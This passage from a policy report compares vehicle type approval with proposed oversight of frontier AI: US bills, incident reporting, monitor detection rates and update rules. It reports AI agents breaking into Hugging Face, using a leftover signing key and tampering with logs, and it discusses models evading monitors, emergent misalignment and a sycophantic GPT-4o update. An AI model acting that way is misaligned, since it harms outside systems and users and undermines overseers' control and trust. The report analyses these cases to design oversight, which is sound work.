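2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
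3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Until then, the courts can hear only constitutional claims.

An order could cover internal use as well as release, and would normally extend to fine-tuned versions and to later models trained largely on the banned model's outputs. Breaking it could cost up to $10 million a day. Such an order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so export controls could not be used for this purpose.

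### Anthropic's draft and the other bills

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress in October 2026. The bill sets almost the same threshold, an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause must be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The main difference is who decides. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before anyone could suspend the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend it first and defend the decision later. Requiring a judge's approval better protects companies against a mistaken or political order. But if a model is helping someone attack a power grid, the attack can continue while the department prepares its court case.

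Under Anthropic's leaked bill, outside evaluators would only have to register with the department. Critics wanted them to be licensed as well, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This is the same problem as with lenient authorities, but with private firms instead of countries. Anthropic said the part of the bill that overrides state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

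Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill, but hadn't published a text when the press described it in September. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could go to court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

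Two stronger proposals appeared in early December, along with a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use.

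| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Approval required | The new regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests and safety standards | The commerce secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In two House committees | Disclosure only | The commerce secretary |
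| FRONTIER Act, revised | New version by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The government |
| Senate draft | No published text | Possible government veto | The government, subject to court challenge |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately, under revision | Outside evaluation | A federal judge |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly creates the kind of approval used for vehicles. The SAFE AI Act comes close, because models would have to meet government standards and the secretary could block a release, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. The others give the government power to intervene, as does a House bill described in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

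The July FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all override some state laws, while the three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Why the default matters

The two kinds of power differ most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the 20 specialists attacking the hypothetical chat service fail, but the assessors suspect a better team would have succeeded. An authority that grants approvals can ask for a longer test and withhold approval until it sees the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to show that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and a gap in the developer's argument would not prove that.

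The powers also fail differently when the government is short of staff. Suppose a testing centre can examine 10 models a year and developers submit 16. If release requires approval, 12 models are waiting after two years, and the last of them is delayed by more than a year. If developers can release without a decision, six models a year reach the public unexamined.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a weakness in a proposal for mandatory government tests. The testing centre couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore have depended on the centre's capacity to finish its tests on time.

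### The case against prior approval

Delay is the most obvious drawback of review. If every review took two months, the public would get each new model two months late. The delay wouldn't grow from one model to the next as long as the authority could run reviews in parallel. Delay would do more harm if competitors abroad faced no review, or if the new model fixed a dangerous flaw in the old one. An authority can save time by starting its work during training, as Salvador proposed, and by handling urgent fixes separately. Even Lorica (2026), who is cautious about new regulation, writes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that short delays to complete safety tests seem a reasonable compromise.

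AEI makes a related argument for transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. This is a good argument against writing pass marks into a statute, but a weak one against requiring approval. The UN vehicle rules also avoid most fixed pass marks, but a manufacturer still has to wait for a decision.

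The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. Private testers could help, but Lorica compares them with the credit-rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis, when the banks issuing the securities paid for the ratings. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with independent standards and a long history of testing how products fail.

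The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turned out to be too risky, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warning. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the developer still chooses and pays them, which encourages leniency. An AI authority could remove this incentive by collecting the fee and assigning the verifier itself, but it would need enough in-house expertise to recognise a poor test.

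Large companies could also use the approval process to their advantage. They can afford lawyers and evaluators, they know the officials, and they may help write rules that keep smaller rivals out. Cost alone seems a weak barrier at the frontier, since a $10 million review adds only 2% to the cost of a $500 million model. The FRONTIER Act also applies its strictest requirements only to the largest companies, though a smaller company might then build a dangerous model with less supervision.

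Applicants' influence over the rules is a more serious worry, especially when an authority has only a handful of applicants and depends on them for information. In September a coalition asked the Senate, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory. These measures would help, but companies can lobby a regulator as well as a legislature. If the authority published its reasons for each approval, outsiders could at least see whether it treated similar applicants alike.

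A country that requires approval may also get foreign models late or not at all, because a developer could launch elsewhere first or decide that a small market isn't worth the trouble. The EU is large enough to make most companies apply, but a country of five million people probably isn't. Mutual recognition would help small countries because a developer could enter their markets without a separate review. However, these countries would have to trust the foreign authority, and its mistakes would harm them too.

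A country also can't fully protect itself from a model by refusing to approve it. It can decline to register a car, but it can't easily stop people from downloading published weights, or protect itself from an attacker who uses a model abroad. The country where a developer is based, however, can cut off access for everyone else. When Anthropic halted its two models in June, foreign customers lost access because of a decision made in Washington, and their own governments had no say in it.

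## Monitoring after release

The EU vehicle rules require manufacturers to collect evidence from vehicles in use and pass it to the authorities, who can act on a danger after release only if they know about it. In-service monitoring draws on the manufacturer's own data and on other sources, while in-service reporting covers what the manufacturer sends to the authorities. A frontier AI developer would need to do both. A popular model produces evidence much faster than a fleet of cars, which gives the developer an advantage over a carmaker.

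### What the car records and the manufacturer reports

Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, an active ADS logs collisions, failures, emergency manoeuvres, safety stops and any exchange with a remote operator. Each entry gives the reason, the position, the time to within a second and the software version. Ordinary lane changes are logged only if they happened in the 30 seconds before something more serious, such as a collision. The Commission recommends room for 2,500 entries, enough for about six months. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The data must survive a crash, and the manufacturer must protect them from tampering.

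The manufacturer reports occurrences, which are safety-related situations involving a vehicle with an ADS. An occurrence is critical if the ADS was engaged during a collision that left someone needing medical assistance, set off an airbag or caused damage above a threshold. Non-critical occurrences include faults, minor incidents and emergency manoeuvres that prevented a crash.

| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
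|---|---|
| Without delay | Critical occurrences |
| One month | Problems it has to remedy, such as driving outside the operating domain or failing to reach a safe stop, and newly discovered scenarios that made it modify the ADS |
| Every year | Totals per hour or kilometre for a longer list, which adds misuse, tampering, lost connections, cybersecurity problems and poor maintenance |

The manufacturer's yearly report must show that the vehicles perform consistently with what the authority assessed before approval. If the manufacturer had predicted one emergency stop per 1,000 hours and the fleet averaged three, it would have to explain the difference. The report must also show that the ADS still meets the requirements and explain how the manufacturer dealt with any significant new problem. Authorities can ask for the underlying data. The manufacturer should disclose any processing it did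 before sharing the data, since it could improve the figures by leaving out trips with incomplete records.

Reportable events include critical occurrences "known to the manufacturer", so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. This is a small problem with cars, because victims, police and insurers notice a serious crash, but it would be a large one with AI, where the developer may be the only party able to link an injury to a model's answer.

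### What the UN rules and their guidance add

The 2026 UN rules, which are not yet in force, distinguish "significant" from "critical" occurrences. In its comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the thresholds would produce many useless reports. An injury counts if the person needs medical attention, which the Alliance thinks could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Damage counts if the car has to be towed, but an automated car may need towing because of one broken sensor.

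The Alliance has an interest in a higher threshold because its members would have to write these reports, but it is probably right about the sensor. An authority could count such events in the yearly totals and ask for individual reports only on the serious ones.

The Alliance prefers the thresholds in the American crash-reporting order. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The agency no longer requires monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report.

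The American order covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a crash would go uncounted if the system handed control back to the driver just beforehand. The EU rules need such a window less, because they let a fully automated vehicle switch to manual driving only when it is stationary. An AI rule would need a much longer window, because an agent might delete a company's backups and nobody would notice until a disk failed weeks or months later.

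Much of the practical detail of the UN rules is in a guidance document that isn't final either. By April 2026 the drafters had agreed on report templates, safety indicators and the handling of confidential information, according to UNECE's *Status of GID for post-deployment provisions, including ISMR*, a progress report from the UN body that hosts the vehicle forum. They were still working on how to measure driving outside the operating domain and how to turn field reports into new test scenarios. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date. Regulators have also set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, and in October the Commission proposed further changes to the reporting rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

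An AI authority would be borrowing a monitoring design with little operating history. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the in-use safety assessment of automated vehicles as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### Events, logs and reporters for an AI service

The three deadlines would work for AI, but some events should move from one deadline to another. The vehicle rules leave cybersecurity problems to the yearly report, whereas an authority would want to hear about stolen model weights the same day. A yearly report would also often describe a model that the developer had already replaced. The table shows a proposed reporting schedule for the hypothetical chat service.

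| Deadline | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | A death or serious injury probably linked to the service; substantial help with a biological weapon or large cyberattack; a model that breaks into outside systems; theft of the weights |
| One month | Use of a tool that the approval excludes; an unsafe stop by an agent; a monitoring failure; a new way round the safeguards, with the remedy |
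| Every three months | Failure rates for each scenario, compared with the forecasts made before release, and the share of failures that the monitor catches |

For an ordinary conversation, the service could store only the configuration identifier, the time, the tools used and any safeguard that was triggered. If the monitor flags a conversation, the service would keep the full text and the reviewer's verdict. Agents need a log of each action they take on a file or an outside system, because their messages may not reveal what they changed. The log also has to be kept where the agents can't access it, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the July 2026 incident.

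Developers would do most of the reporting, but others often learn of harm first. If a hospital builds an assistant on the model and a patient receives the wrong dose, the hospital will know before the developer does. Deployers should therefore report to the developer and the authority at the same time. Outside evaluators should report accidents in their own tests, as Irregular did when it told OpenAI that a model had reached a real website.

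Every reporting deadline also needs a starting point. If the deadline runs from when the company confirms the cause, the company can delay its report by investigating slowly. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a deadline that ran from the first credible sign might have involved an outsider before the attack. It would also produce more false alarms. An authority could accept a two-line first notice and ask for the analysis later.

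### Incident deadlines in AI law

| Rules | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
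| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The Illinois law also includes incident reporting, according to AEI, and the outside audits the law requires could uncover incidents that a developer failed to report.

Reporting deadlines under the EU code run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, which is a little odd, though investigators may need more time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

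California's deadlines are short, but its definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would be reportable only if it met the definition of deception, and lawyers could argue either way. Under the EU code, the break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, unless the AI Act's research exemption applies.

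The public can't yet judge how well these duties work. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Under the EU code, developers send their reports to the Commission's AI Office. Outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 mostly from the companies' own accounts, the outside investigation at OpenAI and the press. An approval authority should publish at least the number of reports from each developer, with the usage figures needed to interpret them.

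### How soon the chat service would notice a breach

The hypothetical service is allowed ten serious harmful outputs a day among its 100 million conversations. At that limit, a monitor that catches half of them would find five on an average day. If harmful outputs arise independently, the probability of finding exactly k in a day is e^(−m)mᵏ/k!, where m is the expected number of detections. With m = 5, the chance of finding 12 or more is about 0.5%, so an alarm set at 12 would go off by chance about twice a year in a service exactly at its limit.

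| Actual harmful outputs per day | Expected detections | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the limit) | 5 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% |
| 30 | 15 | 82% |
| 50 | 25 | 99.9% |

The monitor would reveal a fivefold increase within a day but could easily miss a doubling, which a weekly count would detect more reliably. At the limit, the monitor should find 35 harmful outputs a week, and after a doubling, 70. An alarm set at 52 would detect the doubling in about 99% of weeks and go off by chance about once every four and a half years. The developer could run both daily and weekly alarms.

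Real failures aren't fully independent. A misleading question may spread on social media and produce twenty bad answers in an afternoon, so the alarm would go off more often than the formula predicts. The authority would still want to know about those answers, even if the model hadn't changed.

Cars produce this kind of evidence far more slowly. A fleet of 3,000 automated vehicles, each driving 12 hours a day, covers 36,000 hours daily and needs about 830 days to reach 30 million hours. At the EU's indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours, it would have a fatal crash about every nine months. If the fleet were twice as dangerous, the interval would be about four and a half months, and distinguishing the two rates by deaths alone would take years.

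Vehicle regulators want to use leading indicators, such as near misses, as well as lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries. In October 2026 the Commission presented research to the UN drafting group that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This measure is useful for comparing fleets but less useful for picking out individual dangerous moments, because a fleet has so many normal stretches that even a small share of false alarms would outnumber the real ones.

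The chat service has the same difficulty with its medical limit. It handles a million medical conversations a day, and the limit allows one serious failure every ten days. The monitor would catch half of these failures. At the limit, medical failures are a hundredth as common as failures overall, so the test that detects a doubling of overall failures in a week would need 700 days to detect a doubling of medical failures. A tenfold increase could be detected much sooner. At the limit, the monitor would find an average of one medical failure in 20 days. After a tenfold increase, it would find an average of ten, and an alarm set at five would have a 97% probability of going off in that time.

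Counting blocked answers would give the developer a leading indicator here too. If the model handles a million conversations a day and writes one dangerous medical answer per 10,000, an output filter that stops 999 in every 1,000 of those answers would block about 100 a day and let one through every ten days. If the model got twice as bad, the filter would block about 200 a day, which the developer would notice at once. The developer would have to test the filter separately, because the count would barely change if the filter weakened. If it began to miss one dangerous answer in 100, users would see ten times as many, but the filter would still block about 99 a day.

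This arithmetic does not apply to the service's other acceptance criterion, that nobody can get substantial help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, because a single confirmed success breaches it. For these harms the authority would monitor attempts, particularly those that got further than any before.

### When the monitor catches less than expected

The calculations assume that the monitor catches half of the harmful outputs. If it catches only a quarter, five detections a day mean 20 harmful outputs, twice the limit, yet the alarm rarely goes off. The number of detections would also stay the same if a new model gave twice as many dangerous answers but phrased them so plausibly that the monitor caught half the share it used to.

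The developer can measure the monitor's detection rate by planting known harmful answers among the outputs it reads, without showing them to users. If the monitor catches 50 of 100, the true rate for answers of that kind is probably between 40% and 60%. Five detections a day would then mean about 8 to 13 harmful outputs a day. But planted answers may be easier to catch than the model's own mistakes.

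An authority can use outside reports to check how many real failures a developer's monitor detects. If doctors and users report 20 harmful answers that the developer confirms, and the monitor had already flagged five of them, the estimated detection rate is 25%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 49%. The reported cases may also differ from the rest, since people report harm they can see. Even so, the authority should doubt a claim that the monitor detects 50% of failures. It could make a minimum detection rate a condition of approval, so that developers would no longer benefit from not looking for failures.

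False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000, reviewers get about 1,000 harmless conversations a day along with the five harmful ones. A dozen people could read them all at five minutes each. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the developer would need about 1,200 reviewers. A developer will usually prefer to make the monitor less sensitive or to have another model do the reviewing, and that model may miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor.

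Most monitors check a model's written output, so they can miss a model that behaves well in response to signs that it is being monitored. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, may eventually help. Anthropic said in December 2026 that its monitors based on such research aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An authority could accept them as an additional check, but a safety case shouldn't depend on them.

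### What the developer never sees

A car's sensors register a collision, and the vehicle is usually still there when the police arrive, but the operator of a chat service may have no sign that anything went wrong. Someone who takes a fatal dose after reading a model's answer can't report it, and the family may never learn that a model was involved. Poison centres, hospitals and coroners could ask about AI use in suspicious cases, much as doctors ask which medicines a patient takes, and send the results to the authority. Some of these reports would be false leads, because a person who asked a model about a drug may have had other reasons for taking it.

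Harm can also come from several services used together. A careful attacker might ask one company's model for the first half of a plan and another company's for the second, so each developer would see a fairly ordinary conversation. This is a good reason to send reports to a public body, which could connect those from both companies, but only if at least one monitor had flagged something.

Privacy limits what the developer can log. When investigators retrieve ADS entries along with a European car's crash data, those entries must not contain the date, the time or anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. They give the timing of each event only as seconds before or after the trigger. This works well for a crash because the important events happen within half a minute. Misuse of a model may extend over weeks and many accounts, and investigators would not see the pattern in a log without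 identities. The service could replace names with account codes and require a legal order to link a code to a person. That wouldn't help with business customers whose contracts forbid the developer to keep their conversations. The developer has to monitor those conversations as they happen or leave the monitoring to the customer.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers without sending the developer any logs. Companies that host copies could report incidents, but people with bad intentions would avoid using those companies. The developer can search forums for modified versions and known misuse, and the authority can collect reports from victims. Neither can calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many conversations people have had with the copies. An authority that approves the publication of weights should therefore expect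 almost no evidence from later monitoring.

The vehicle model does not cover internal use, for a different reason. In-service reports concern vehicles on the road, and a prototype in the manufacturer's garage harms nobody outside it. An AI prototype can harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries cover what the developer expects, while actual events must be reported only if they meet the law's narrow definition of an incident. For AI, the duty to log and report would have to begin when the developer first gives a model tools and lets it work unattended, which may be months before the developer applies for approval.

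## Reopening an approval after a change or a field finding

An approval covers the system the authority examined. The manufacturer may later change that system, or experience on the road may show that it was never as safe as the evidence suggested. Vehicle law deals with changes mainly through rules on software updates. A finding that the system is dangerous can lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer repairs vehicles already in use, or to the loss of permission to operate.

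### Which updates go back to the authority

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers software updates to vehicles. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for the way it manages updates, which is separate from the one for safety management. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), an Indian test agency's guide based on the UN's own guidance, describes what happens next:

1. The manufacturer assesses whether the update affects anything the authority approved, directly or indirectly, and records its reasons.
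2. If the update has no such effect, as with many bug fixes, the manufacturer can install it without contacting the authority.
3. If it may have an effect, the manufacturer applies for an extension of the approval or a new one, and waits for the answer before installing the update.
4. The authority periodically audits a sample of these records, including updates the manufacturer chose not to report.

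UNECE requires the manufacturer to assess whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any altered function affects the approval. Correcting a spelling mistake on the dashboard affects none of these. An update that lets a robotaxi drive in heavier rain changes its operating domain, so the old tests probably no longer cover the vehicle.

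The manufacturer compares the updated vehicle with the version the authority approved, as well as with the previous software. Otherwise it could make a large change in small steps. If each update to an AI service raised the rate of harmful answers by 5%, no update would look alarming compared with the previous one, but the rate would double after about 14.

This procedure relies on engineers working out what an update will affect. They can trace which parts of a car exchange data with the updated one, although ICAT accepts that this has limits. Tracing is much harder with a language model because the same weights produce all its behaviour. ICAT also tells manufacturers to consider whether an update could change the result of an approval test under the original test conditions. A model could pass every old test after an update and still behave worse in situations the tests don't cover.

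### When a certificate lapses

Under the European Commission's rules, the expiry or withdrawal of a safety management certificate counts as a change to the approval of every vehicle type it covered. The authority can withdraw those approvals if the vehicles no longer meet the conditions. Under Regulation No. 156, by contrast, existing approvals stay valid when the certificate for managing updates expires. In May 2026, UN experts were reviewing proposals on the continued validity of approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

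This difference makes some sense. A car that gets no more updates is still the car the authority approved, but an ADS becomes less safe if its manufacturer stops looking for new hazards. An AI service also needs constant attention, since people keep finding ways round its safeguards. But shutting it down because an audit is late would hurt its users. Until the developer passes the audit, an authority could instead let it repair safeguards but not add tools or users.

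### Cruise's suspension in California

The United States has no type approval system, so neither of the following cases involved reopening a type approval. California suspended a company's permits to operate, and Waymo recalled software that no federal agency had approved.

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

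Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they hadn't described the dragging aloud.

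On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. This was 22 days after the crash but only 11 days after the DMV received the full video. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop all driverless operations in the city.

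The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) attributes the suspension to the vehicles' performance and to misrepresented safety information. Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver. The crash involved a car operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV also suspended the driverless testing permit because the test cars might behave the same way. An AI authority should likewise check every service that uses a faulty model, even if the incident involved only one.

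The suspension had no set length. To have it lifted, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. Cruise could request a hearing within 60 days, but the request wouldn't pause the suspension. Final orders under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would lapse after 90 days unless renewed. California's approach is safer when the company holds most of the evidence, but it needs a clearer standard than the order's "appropriate action". Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

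### Waymo's school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out while stopped for children. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a video showed a case in Atlanta the month before. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases after its school year began. Waymo said nobody had been injured.

Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with NHTSA in December, less than three months after the Atlanta case. This was legally a recall, although the update was already complete and no car had to visit a garage.

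Nobody had to approve the repair. The service kept running, so Waymo did not have to demonstrate anything to resume it. The Austin school district reported further cases after the update. It asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

A type-approval authority could have tested the update on a track with a school bus before accepting it. It could also have imposed the restriction the Austin district wanted. Suspending the whole service would have been hard to justify if the cars were otherwise safer than human drivers, but keeping them away from schools for an hour or two a day would have caused little disruption.

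### How an event becomes a test

The European Commission's rules require manufacturers to have processes for dealing with new traffic scenarios and for updating vehicles already on the road. In the Cruise case, a person was under a car at a junction in San Francisco. To turn this event into a scenario, engineers would remove the incidental details and keep the dangerous situation, in which an ADS has to decide whether to move after a collision when someone may be underneath.

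They would then vary details such as the person's position, whether the sensors can detect the person, and whether the ADS has correctly identified the point of impact. Most of these cases can run in simulation, and inspectors can repeat a few on a track with a dummy. To pass, the car must stay where it is until someone confirms that it's safe to move.

An event can also expose a weakness in the rules. Under the EU rules as adopted in 2022, an ADS involved in a crash should aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, which the Cruise car tried to do. That provision has no explicit exception for a person under the vehicle, although the general duty to protect human life would presumably take priority.

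Other manufacturers need to run the new test too. Regulators discussed using monitoring reports and investigations in this way at a workshop in Paris in September 2025, according to UNECE's *Summary of the GRVA workshop on scenarios* (2025). UNECE's *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information* then proposed a group to share what investigators learn from incidents. The resulting task force has two years to develop procedures, but its terms of reference, in UNECE's *ESRI*, bar it from proposing scenarios for use in regulations or a regulatory catalogue. Other manufacturers could therefore learn about a case like Cruise's without having to pass a test based on it.

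The method would work for AI incidents, such as an OpenAI model's use of a leftover signing key before the Hugging Face break-in. To turn that incident into a test, evaluators could leave keys and passwords that the task doesn't require in test environments, varying their location and usefulness. The model passes if it reports them without using them. An authority could run this test on every approved service that includes agents, and keep some versions secret.

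### A decision table for AI services

The table below adapts these routes to the hypothetical chat service. In it, "notify" means to tell the authority and go ahead. A partial retest covers selected evidence, while a full reassessment covers every pillar. A restriction removes a function or excludes a group of users, and a withdrawal ends the approval.

| Trigger | First response | When to go further |
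|---|---|---|
| New weights from a new training run | Reassess fully before release | Restrict or withdraw the old model too if the tests reveal a danger they share |
| Fine-tuning of the approved weights | Retest part: all automated tests and a short attack by specialists | Reassess fully if a failure rate rises clearly above that of the version first approved |
| Changed safeguards | Notify if the change only adds protection; otherwise retest part before release | Restrict the affected function if specialists get through |
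| New tools or longer unattended work | Retest part in a sealed environment | Reassess fully if the model could now act on outside systems |
| Wider access | Notify for more users of the same kind; retest part for new languages or groups | Restrict access to the earlier users if the new group faces more failures |
| Serious incident | Restrict the affected function at once, then retest part | Withdraw if the developer can't correct the cause or has hidden evidence |
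| A better way of using the unchanged model | Notify, then retest part for dangerous capabilities | Restrict if they have risen sharply; reassess fully if the safety case relied on the model being incapable |

The developer needs to be able to add protection quickly, before testing it thoroughly. A new filter may block harmless medical questions, but that is usually better than leaving a known weakness open for a month, and the developer can test for unnecessary refusals after installing it.

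The last trigger has no real equivalent in vehicle law. Users can make a model more capable without changing the model itself, by giving it better instructions or using software that lets several copies work together. The developer may not know about such a method, so the authority should also accept reports from outside researchers. With each test result, it should record the most effective method known at the time, so that people can later tell whether the result is out of date.

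Once the authority has imposed a restriction, the developer should have to show that lifting it is safe, as Cruise had to. The authority should also have a deadline for examining the developer's evidence, because without one the restriction could become a withdrawal of approval that nobody has to justify.

### One trigger followed to a decision

Suppose the chat service was approved four months ago. The 20 specialists who attacked it before approval got no substantial help with a biological weapon or large cyberattack, even with the filters off. Then a researcher publishes a method in which several copies of a model divide up a task and check one another's work.

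| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher publishes the method |
| 1 | The developer notifies the authority |
| 5 | With the method, the model solves 31 of 100 secret hacking tasks; without it, 8 |
| 6 | The authority restricts code execution to users who have verified their identity |
| 50 | The specialists finish a new six-week attack, using the method |

If the method made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 31 against 8 less than once in a thousand trials. The authority therefore has a good reason to restrict code execution before the longer exercise begins. It leaves the rest of the service running, because the method needs code execution to work and ordinary conversations are no more dangerous than before.

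In the new exercise, none of the 20 specialists succeeds with the filters on, but five succeed with them off. The service still meets its acceptance criterion, as the developer argues, but the approval originally relied on both the model's limited ability and the filters, and now it relies on the filters alone. Because only 20 specialists were tested, the true success rate for people like them with the filters on could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

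The authority doesn't withdraw the approval, because nobody got past the filters. It keeps the restriction and asks 40 other specialists to attack the filters for six weeks. If they all fail too, the upper bound drops to about 5%, and the authority restores code execution around day 95. If anyone succeeds, the restriction stays until the developer repairs the filters and the authority retests them.

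Honest users would lose a useful tool for three months because of an attack that might never have happened, and the authority would have to judge whether a 5% bound justifies that loss. The short test on day 5 at least prevents anyone from triggering a restriction just by publishing an exaggerated claim.

### Small updates with broad effects

The table requires all automated tests after fine-tuning, even if the developer changed only one skill, because the training can affect unrelated behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming. A developer that retested only the model's programming would have missed this.

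Running every test won't reveal a problem that none of them covers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI explained in May that the update combined several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later said it should have paid more attention to the testers.

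The decision table might not have stopped this update either, since the model would probably have passed the automated tests. An authority could require the developer to investigate testers' doubts before release, even if the testers can't explain them. This would delay some harmless updates. But the testers noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, and a few more days of testing would have been less disruptive than the rollback.

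A hosted service can recover quickly if the developer keeps the previous version ready. Under Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer must ensure that a car can return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails. An AI approval should cover the previous configuration for a set period, perhaps 90 days, so that the developer can return to it without waiting for permission. The developer would tell the authority the same day. A rollback doesn't help if the old version has the same fault, and it can't undo advice that users have already followed.

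### Changes agreed in advance

OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within 2026. If a full reassessment took three months, OpenAI might be ready to replace a model soon after the authority approved it. Developers also change filters, instructions and tools between releases, so an authority that fully reassessed every change would soon have a long queue.

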